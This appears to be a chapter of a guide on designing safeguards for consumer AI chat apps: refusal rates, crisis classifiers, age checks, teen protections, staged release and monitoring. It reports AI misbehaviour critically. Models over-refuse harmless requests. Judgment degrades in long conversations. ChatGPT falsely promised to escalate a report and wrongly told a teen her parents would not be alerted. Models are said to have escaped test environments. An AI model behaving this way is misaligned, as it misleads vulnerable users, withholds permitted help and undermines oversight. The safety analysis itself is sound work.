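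If the chat app refused 0.05 percent of messages, it would refuse 100,000 a week, some of them with good reason. That rate will probably be hard to match with the crisis classifier, because in everyday conversation people talk about grief, medicine and despair far more often than they ask about nerve agents.

A company may also accept more wrongful blocks for a while. For Claude Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false positives. This makes sense when letting a harmful request through could have grave consequences, but the company should set a date to review the margin because it may otherwise become permanent.

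### Over-refusal by the model itself

A model's training also affects how readily it refuses, although the maker can't adjust this with a single number. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that resembles a violent one. Stronger safety training can make a model refuse more of the harmful requests it receives, but also more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

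A model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The models wrongly refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless prompts, and these rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. With only 21 models, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but some models clearly do better than others on both measures. The chat app's company should therefore compare suppliers on both before adjusting thresholds.

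Like red-teaming, these benchmarks don't measure how often failures happen in everyday use. System cards have the same limitation, but they can show what happens when a company changes one guardrail. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, as a developer might first use it, and with a near-final version of the prompt for its own consumer app:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | With the app's prompt |
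|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless reply | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Single messages suggesting suicide or self-harm risk that got a harmless reply | 99.30% | 100% |
| Harmless questions about suicide or self-harm refused | 0% | 0.45% |
| Long conversations about suicide or self-harm handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |

The prompt cut harmful replies to about a tenth of their earlier rate but caused a few wrongful refusals. Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards it uses in production, and it graded harmful replies strictly. Many of the failures involved illegal drugs. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer, which some health workers would consider the right answer.

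Anthropic reports that the newer Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests and that its mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored 69 percent without a system prompt and 90 percent with one.

### Long conversations

The most worrying figure in the table is the 60 percent for long conversations. The 99.30 percent for single messages comes from a different test, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much protection weakens. In the long-conversation test, a simulated user followed a set of tactics over several turns, and one inappropriate reply failed the whole conversation. Even if each reply independently had a 99.3 percent chance of being appropriate, only about 87 percent of 20-reply conversations would have no inappropriate replies.

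But Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model's judgment got worse as conversations went on. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. In the suicide and self-harm conversations, it tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it. Anthropic added an instruction against this to its app's system prompt, which partly fixed the problem.

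A company that rents the model doesn't get this prompt automatically. The chat app's maker might see the 94 percent in the system card and expect its own app to do as well, but the app's starting point is closer to the 60 percent. The margins of error are wide (14 points for the lower figure and 7 for the higher), but the improvement is large enough to justify writing a careful prompt and testing it over long conversations. The prompt didn't improve the score in long conversations about elections, where the model scored 90 percent without it and 88 percent with it.

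Classifiers also need the earlier part of a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates each reply in its full context because attackers could exploit weaknesses in the previous system, which examined outputs in isolation. For the chat app, context also makes flags more accurate. Suppose 10 percent of people who received the crisis response in the past 30 days are in crisis again this week. If the classifier keeps its 90 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false alarm rate for this group, about 91 percent of its flags will be correct, compared with 12 percent among all users. So the company can use a lower threshold for the user who returns on Thursday than for someone without that history who asks the same question.

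### Finding out who gets blocked

Wrongful refusals are more common on some topics than others. Many of those in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects. One model declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23 percent of harmless requests in Anthropic's 2025 tests, but *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety* reports that these were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Someone who works with trafficking victims could therefore have a serious problem despite the low average.

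Voice may add to the problem. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio models on harmless requests that seem harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent of them. Refusals fell on average when the models also received a written description of the background. Changing the system prompt had less predictable effects. Compared with prompts that stressed helpfulness, prompts that called for more scrutiny made some models refuse more, but had little effect on others or reduced refusals in certain categories. The chat app's team can't assume a prompt it tuned on typed messages will work the same way when people speak.

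Overall figures are also of little use for comparing languages or dialects. Anthropic ran its tests in seven languages, but the card combines them into one rate, so a maker can't tell whether Hindi speakers get more refusals than English speakers. The chat app's company has to check this itself. It could collect 300 harmless conversations, with consent, from each group of users it is concerned about and run them through the classifier at the low threshold. A 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 3 flags in a group, and an 8 percent rate about 24, a clear difference. Testing the high threshold would take several thousand conversations per group, because at a 0.1 percent rate most samples of 300 would produce no flags.

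The team also needs crisis conversations from each group, since a classifier that misreads a dialect may also miss real crises in it. These are much harder to collect. If the classifier caught 180 of 200 crisis conversations, its measured sensitivity would be 90 percent, plus or minus about 4 points. Across the whole app, it could be missing between roughly 900 and 2,100 people a week.

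## Protecting children and people in crisis

A plain answer about painkiller doses is more dangerous if the user is 14, but a chat app needs her age to treat her differently. This affects many users, since Torney (2025) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions.

### Finding out who is under 18

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
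| Age declaration | The user enters a date of birth | A child can enter a false one |
| Age prediction | A model estimates age from how someone uses the app | It misses some children and misjudges some adults |
| Face check | Software estimates age from a selfie | It struggles to tell 17 from 18, and someone has to handle the image |
| Document check | A service inspects an identity card | It shuts out people without one, and a leak could tie names to private chats |

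Makers increasingly combine these methods. ChatGPT asks for a date of birth, then predicts age from signals such as conversation topics, times of use and account age, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test of OpenAI's teen version by the child-safety group Common Sense Media. *OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT* explains that an adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification service.

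Even a good age predictor will misclassify many adults as teenagers. Suppose a million of the chat app's ten million weekly users are under 18, and 400,000 of them gave an adult's date of birth. A predictor that identifies 80 percent of those and misclassifies 3 percent of the nine million adults would move 320,000 teenagers and 270,000 adults to the teen settings. Nearly half of the people moved would be adults, and 80,000 teenagers would keep the adult settings.

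Some of those adults will not want to send a selfie to a company that also holds their most private conversations. But checking everyone's face or documents would require ten million checks instead of at most 270,000. The company can further reduce the burden on adults by matching its response to the strength of the evidence, as it does with crisis flags. It could switch off romantic role-play without any check when the signs of youth are weak, and apply the full teen settings when they are strong. The verification service should tell the company only whether the user is over 18, and then delete the image.

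Age prediction can also be slow. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days talking about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched to the teen version. OpenAI replied that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protections in the meantime (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

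A seven-day test can't rule out that the chat app would switch a user to its teen settings on the tenth day, but a child can have many conversations before then. The app could apply those settings as soon as a user says she is 13, since this would do little harm if she was joking.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. By autumn 2025 the company faced questions from regulators and several lawsuits over harm to young users, including one about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after talking to one of its chatbots. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had also found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she said she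 was a child.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still make images and reread their old chats, and that the company promised other ways to create videos and stories.

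Character.AI at first tried to identify minors by the kinds of characters users chose to talk to. It planned to use its own age-checking tool together with services such as Persona, and to ask for face or identity checks if those weren't enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

Character.AI's ban on users under 18 upset many teenagers. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* reports that a 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with the bots, and that another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said the decision had not been very hard.

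Users who know that a companion is artificial can still grieve for it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found this in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers or relevant to them. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a Berkeley bioethicist warned before the ban that young people who detached from a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide.

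Some evidence supports this worry. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 occasions when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. It compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before each change with those from the 14 days after, using unrelated forums to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by about 11.5 percent, although the plausible range is from a slight fall to a rise of 25 percent. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as exported chats or continued access to an older version.

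These are averages for many kinds of change, so they don't show what Character.AI's ban did. They also describe posts in enthusiast forums, not diagnoses. But they support phasing a companion out with notice and practical help. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and kept old chats readable, which was better than a sudden cut-off. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the ban much needed, but points out that no major companion platform has designed a proper ending, such as a farewell from the character. A maker could use that farewell to help a teenager name a person to talk to instead.

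The ban protects only the minors the company identifies. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age enforcement as weak and reports, anecdotally, that young people still get in. Those who are kept out may go to other sites. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), dozens of home-made companion sites have appeared since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. One of them, Seewa AI, was built in three weeks and promises encrypted conversations, but its creator can read all of them. The timing doesn't prove that teenagers have moved to such sites, and nobody seems to have counted how many have.

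Lawyers for the families also object that the ban doesn't change the product's design. Meetali Jain, who represents several plaintiffs, told Bloomberg Government (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025) that adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. Jain is right that an age limit doesn't help adults who become dependent. But for a product built around relationships with characters, removing open-ended chat eliminates the main hazard for every child the company correctly identifies, which a filter on individual messages can't do.

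### What ChatGPT for Teens restricts

OpenAI chose to keep teenagers on ChatGPT and change how it behaves for them. On 18 August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model. It applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 and to those OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version adds safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. It is not supposed to engage in romantic talk, foster emotional reliance or present itself as having feelings. It suggests breaks and steers homework questions towards Study Mode, which gives hints before answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can block the app during Quiet Hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations.

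Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported failures in five key areas. In its own summary, the group criticises the parental alerts, the support for teenagers in crisis, the chatbot's friend-like manner, Study Mode and the age prediction described above.

The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the replies to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

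| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77 to 74 percent is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines, about 20 prompts, is more convincing. But Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not be the cause. The stronger criticism is that in both periods about a quarter of the replies gave no resource, while the group's standard is that 95 percent should give one.

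OpenAI told Axios that its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources for under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true. Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Unneeded referrals like these can raise a company's total without reaching more people in crisis.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT generally refused to engage in sexual role-play or to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. But its friend-like manner barely changed. The testers sent the same 168 prompts about relationships and growing up before and after the launch, and most replies were functionally identical. When a tester said friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it still told her she didn't have to stop.

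### Handing a person in crisis over to people

A crisis response should help the user, whether a teenager or an adult, reach someone who can act. The chat app could ask whether the user is safe now and whether they have taken anything, then show a button that calls the crisis line. It should also encourage them to contact someone nearby, and it should stay available while they do.

The questions matter because the answers can reveal that a worrying conversation is an emergency. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the prompts that called for a crisis resource included a question, often about whether the user was safe. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. Such questions were almost absent even from replies to messages like one about a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering.

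Other parts of a product can interfere with a crisis response. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked a tester to rate the app. Another tester, who had described hearing voices and not sleeping for days, was asked to choose between two versions of a reply. A chat app can prevent this by sending its crisis classifier's output to the interface as well as the model, so that surveys and promotions stop.

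A user may also try to take back what she said. After one tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT said it had removed the details from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. The chat app could delete a user's words on request but keep the date of the crisis response for 30 days, so that its classifier can still use it as a warning sign.

### Parental controls and alerts

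Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's parental alerts by creating more than a dozen new accounts and linking each to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have ended before then, according to Fried and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many, so the disagreement is hard to settle. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies it evaluates.

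Older accounts produced four alerts over several weeks of testing. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history, but its tests don't cleanly separate history from the linking delay. Linking new accounts a day before the first conversation could separate the two. Whatever the cause, parents who link an account because of an immediate worry need to know that alerts won't work right away.

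An alert can also put a child in danger. One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father, and the testers had her say he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. For a child like her, alerting the linked parent might be worse than sending no alert. Common Sense Media wants alerts to include the time and more details of the conversation, which would help most parents act but would also give an abusive parent more to use against their child.

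The chat app could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when they set up the account. If a conversation suggests abuse at home, a trained reviewer should decide whom to contact before the app sends anything to a parent. The app must also tell teenagers the truth about who may be alerted. ChatGPT told one tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, although the account had parental notifications turned on.

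The time controls were easier to get around. Teenagers could escape Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device. The chat app can avoid this fault by using its own clock and the time zone the parent chose. During Study Hours, when new chats open in Study Mode, teenagers could delete the "@study" at the start of a message and get a finished assignment. OpenAI says this flexibility is deliberate. That is a reasonable choice for homework, but parents should know which controls their child can override.

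Parental controls help only the families who use them. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, and Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The most important protections should therefore work without a parent's involvement.

### Companion apps and toys

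Other products have done badly in similar tests. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford psychiatrists found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit talk of suicide better than before, but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. Common Sense Media (2026) judged Grok, which includes AI companions, unsafe for teenagers because it identified minors poorly and often produced sexual and violent material. These results complicate the group's call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now, since some would probably turn to a product with weaker protections.

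Specialised products, at least, can do better. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps about 13 conditions. It rated one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk but found a safer approach in mental health apps designed for teenagers, where explicit disclosures during testing led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A general chat app has far more users and more false alarms, so it may not be able to call every family, but it could reserve calls for the most serious cases.

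AI toys need different guardrails. They don't need an age check because the maker already knows the user is a child, and a four-year-old can't read a crisis message. In the toy tests described earlier, guardrails didn't block unsuitable replies, and some filters weakened in long conversations.

A toy maker can remove much of this risk by limiting the toy to stories, songs and games that people have checked. A maker that allows open conversation should test how long the finished toy's filters take to weaken, and set sessions to end before then. Parents should also be able to hear what the toy says without the company storing a child's voice indefinitely.

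### Whether the measures reduce harm

There is little direct evidence that any of these measures has reduced injuries or deaths. Common Sense Media's tests used invented teenagers and measured replies and alerts. OpenAI's reported improvements in sensitive conversations also concern replies, and a count of hotline displays doesn't show whether anyone called. Accounts of teenagers' grief show that Character.AI's ban hurt some users, but no comparable study has measured its benefit.

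The measures may still be useful. Refusing to give a child a method of self-harm is sensible even without a trial, and deaths are too rare for most companies to detect a change in them. But makers could measure outcomes closer to the harm. The chat app's company could record how many people tap the crisis line, and ask those who agree to a follow-up whether they reached someone and whether it helped.

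Alerts need a follow-up too. A few weeks after each alert, the company could separately ask the parent what they did and the teenager what happened at home, with a clinician ready to step in if the answers suggest danger. If the company closes a feature to minors, it could follow volunteers from that group, with their parents' consent, to learn whether they sleep better, see friends more or move to another app.

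## Deciding on release and watching the product afterwards

The chat app's new version has a longer memory and a warmer personality. The team has analysed its hazards, tested it and chosen guardrails, and an executive now has to decide whether to release it to ten million people. The executive needs a written record of the hazards, the guardrail against each one, the test results and the risks that remain. The executive accepts those remaining risks by signing, but they are the part teams are most tempted to leave out, because it is unpleasant to write that the app will miss hundreds of people in crisis every week.

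### Conditions, and who can stop a launch

The team should fix its release conditions before it sees any results, as it did for the user trial. Otherwise, if the crisis classifier catches 88 percent of test cases and the limit was 90, someone will argue that 88 was always good enough. That argument may be right, so the company can change a limit if it records the old limit, the new one, who changed it and why.

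Release conditions achieve little if nobody can enforce them. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security in the company's internal tests of new models. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The case concerned internal testing, but anyone who raises a doubt shortly before a consumer launch faces the same pressure.

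The chat app's company could let its head of safety hold any launch. Only the chief executive could overrule a hold, and would have to give written reasons. The chief executive may still overrule too often, but there will be a record of it.

Metrics and expert judgment will sometimes conflict, as they did before OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update. An expert's concern should be enough to delay a version with good metrics, but a version that failed a release condition should not launch even if an expert approves it. To keep a vague concern from blocking a launch indefinitely, the company can give the expert and the team five working days to turn it into a test. If the test finds no problem and the expert still objects, the executive decides whether to launch, and the objection goes into the record. Delay can also do harm, especially when the update fixes a fault in the crisis response,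 so the team should ship that fix separately.

### Staged release

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised the company for releasing products and improving the guardrails as problems appear. He wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

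Robinson is right that some users will encounter a fault before the company does, but a staged release limits how many. Consider a crisis response that fails one in every hundred people who need it. It would fail about 150 people in its first week if the company released it to all ten million users at once, but one or two if it went to 1 percent of them.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has unusually clear stages. An AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, also describes a random safety review of about 10 percent of later renewals.

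How rare a fault could this schedule detect? Suppose these three stages follow one another, each patient gets one renewal, the physician notices every error and the error rate stays constant:

| Prescriptions checked so far | Highest plausible error rate if the physician has found none | Chance of having seen an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of having seen an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
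|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Almost certain | 71% |
| 3,000 (after 17,500 more renewals, sampled at 10 percent) | 0.1% | Almost certain | 95% |

If one renewal in every thousand is wrong, the pilot has a 78 percent chance of getting through the 250 patients in its first stage before anyone sees an error. After that, physicians find errors only once patients have the prescription. This level of checking may be tolerable for renewals, since a doctor has already prescribed the drug once, but it would be far too weak for answers to questions about overdoses.

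The random sample is better at catching sudden changes. If it covered 50 renewals a week and an update raised the error rate to 2 percent, it would have a 64 percent chance of including an error in the first week and an 87 percent chance within two. But a physician who sees only what the patient told the AI won't know about an allergy the patient forgot to mention.

What the company counts also matters. Stanford puts the first stage at 250 patients, but Dinsmore puts it at 250 renewals for each class of drug. With 192 drugs, 250 patients in total would average little more than one per drug, and physicians might never see how the AI handles the less common ones. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that in Doctronic's own data, the AI agreed with doctors in more than 99 percent of cases, but an overall figure like that could hide one drug the AI often gets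 wrong.

The chat app should therefore count crisis conversations instead of users. A release to 1,000 people would include one or two people in crisis a week, and the company would learn almost nothing about the crisis response from them. A release to 100,000 would include about 150, and the classifier would flag about 135 of them at its low threshold. Reviewers would have to read about 1,100 flagged cases a week to find those 135. After a little over two weeks they would have 300 real crisis conversations, and if the app handled all of them well, its failure rate would probably be below 1 percent. With a million users, they would have 3,000 in the same time, and if the app handled all of those well, the rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. These rates don't cover the crises that the classifier missed, which the company has to look for separately.

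### Sampling chats and listening to users

At the low threshold, the classifier misses about 1,500 people in crisis each week, among almost 9.9 million people it doesn't flag. Reviewers who picked unflagged users at random would have to read about 6,600 people's chats to find one missed crisis.

They can do better by starting just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,500 are among the 50,000 unflagged people with the highest scores. One in 50 of that group would be in crisis, so reading the chats of 500 of them would turn up about ten. A small random sample is still necessary because the classifier will score some chats from people in crisis as completely harmless.

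User reports can reveal harms that no classifier looks for, but only if they reach someone. For almost a month, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusion that the world's fate was in his hands. When he recovered, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through more than a million words of the transcripts and found that ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally", which it could not do. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a company that ran such tools on live chats and acted on the results could have noticed his case before he reported it.

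In the chat app, any mention of reporting a problem should bring up a real form, and the user should get a reference number from the company. Testers should check that the model never claims to have filed a report itself.

A company that tracks complaints needs to set an alarm level for each kind. If about 40 people a week normally complain that the app is too flattering, an alarm set at 60 would go off by chance about once in ten years. A company that tracked 20 kinds of complaint this way would get about two false alarms a year, which is manageable. News coverage will cause more false alarms, because it prompts many people to write in at once. The company should also track unusual praise, like the emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025.

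### What should trigger a new review

Some events should reopen the hazard analysis even when every figure looks normal:

| Event | What the chat app's team redoes |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All regression tests, the long-conversation tests and the check of the grader model |
| The app launches in a new country | Crisis numbers, slang and dialect tests, age settings |
| A new feature ships | The control structure and the FMEA rows for every part it touches |
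| One grave incident | The analysis of that hazard, and a search for similar cases |
| An alarm goes off | Whatever the complaints or samples point to |

OpenAI retested its safety summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, and found that the summaries improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. The company also checked ordinary chats and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. The chat app's team should run both checks after a model update, because a guardrail can still reduce the hazard while making ordinary chats worse.

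### Rollback and notice

A company can go back to the previous version only if that version still runs. The chat app's maker rents its model, so the supplier may have retired the old model, and the new version of the app may have stored users' memories in a format the previous version can't read. The team should practise a rollback before each major launch. It should also be able to switch off the new memory feature without affecting the rest of the app, and the engineer on duty should be free to do so at any hour without a meeting.

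Users may demand a rollback because they prefer the old model. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* reports that when the more muted GPT-5 replaced OpenAI's previous model in August 2025, the backlash led the company to partly restore the old one within 24 hours. A restored model should meet the current release conditions, however popular it is.

Rollback doesn't help people who have already acted on a bad reply. If the app told some users the wrong dose, the company should message them, say what was wrong and tell them what to do now. Clinicians should write any notice to people who were in crisis. The company may also have to inform a regulator. It then adds each confirmed incident to the hazard analysis as a new loss scenario or FMEA row, with an occurrence rating that is measured rather than guessed, and turns the conversation into a regression test.

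### Human review under load

Reading flagged chats can overwhelm a small team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages. One member, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The group could not keep up with the disturbing content.

A review team can fall behind even when it looks well staffed. At the high threshold, the chat app gets about 21,000 cases a week and needs 44 reviewers. If a celebrity's suicide raised weekly cases by 10 percent and the company added no reviewers, the backlog would reach about 8,500 cases after four weeks. A person flagged then would wait nearly three days if reviewers took cases in the order they arrived. The company should have reviewers take the gravest cases first and keep some trained staff in reserve. It should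 also decide what the app does automatically when a grave case has waited an hour, such as showing the crisis line again and asking whether the user is safe.

OpenAI says that trained staff review automated flags in context, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It tells the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

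The figure can't support that claim by itself. OpenAI did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people, how many led to charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, had also criticized the lack of historical comparisons in the company's 2025 mental health statistics and called for regular public reports. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to specific measures.

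One of the two cases that OpenAI cited shows how hard referrals are to judge. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so the arrest was in June, before the quarter that OpenAI counted. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. If so, they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. A company that makes a referral should preserve both sides of the conversation.

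Failing to refer someone to the authorities can be far worse. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Court filings allege that OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026).

OpenAI is also adding guardrails that act before a referral. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end chats in which the user fixates on violence. These measures don't have to wait for a reviewer, but ending a chat also stops the company from seeing what the person is planning.

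At ChatGPT's rate per user, the chat app would make about two referrals a quarter. Its reviewers would get almost no practice, so they should rehearse with invented cases and have a lawyer and a clinician on call.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and many don't expect a stranger to read them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. This programme is separate from the review of threats. *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that opting out does not remove earlier chats, and that memory summaries can give reviewers personal context even without a username.

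OpenAI has said it aims in the long term to encrypt messages on the user's device, which would keep them private from everyone else, including the company. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, could reach a small, vetted team.

That would protect most users well, but it would end the sampling of unflagged chats, so the company could no longer count the crises its classifier misses. The company could instead ask for volunteers who let reviewers sample their chats for safety alone. Volunteers will differ from other users, and people in crisis may be less likely to sign up, so the sample would give only a rough estimate of missed crises. Reviewers should see no names until they decide someone needs help, and nobody should reuse the chats they review for training or marketing.

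### A release record for the chat app

With invented results, the record for the new version could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 9.0, adults only; teenagers stay on 8.4 |
| Changes | Warmer personality; memory keeps personal details for 30 days instead of 7 |
| Main hazards | Overdose information to a user in crisis; dependence; reinforced delusions; a partner reading the user's memories |
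| Guardrails | Classifier receives the date of the last crisis response; stronger model takes over and leaves out amounts; whole-conversation classifier for delusions; passcode on memories |
| Condition 1, set 2 February | No overdose amounts in the Monday-and-Thursday test. **Met:** no failures in 3,000 varied conversations, so the rate is probably below 0.1% |
| Condition 2, set 2 February | Classifier catches at least 90% of test crises. **Met:** 282 of 300, or 94%, plus or minus 3 points |
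| Condition 3, set 2 February | Trial rules out a rise in heavy users' dependence of 0.2 standard deviations or more. **Met:** 0.02, plausible range −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Open objection | One clinician finds the replies to bereaved users too eager. A test of 200 such conversations stayed within the flattery standard. She still disagrees |
| Remaining risks | At full release, the classifier misses about 900 people in crisis a week; nobody knows the effect on dependence after three months; only 40 test crises were in Tagalog |
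| Decision | Staged release. Signed by the chief operating officer, who does not own the launch date; head of safety agrees |
| Stages | 100,000 adults until reviewers have read 300 crisis conversations; one million until they have read 3,000; then all adults |
| Pause at once if | A reply gives an overdose amount to a user in crisis, or a grave case waits more than an hour for review. The engineer on duty can roll back without asking |
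| Weekly checks | 500 volunteers' chats from just below the crisis threshold, 100 at random and 50 about grief; complaint and praise trends |
| Next review | In 90 days, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the app enters a new country or a new feature ships |

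## What the law asks of product makers

In the chat app's release record, the company acknowledges that the app will miss about 900 people in crisis a week. If one of them dies, the family's lawyer can demand that page in court. Whether it helps the company or the family depends partly on what the family has to prove.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so details vary. Three claims matter most to a chat app's maker:

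| Claim | What the plaintiff (the person suing) has to show | What it could mean for the chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | The memory never told the classifier about Monday's crisis |
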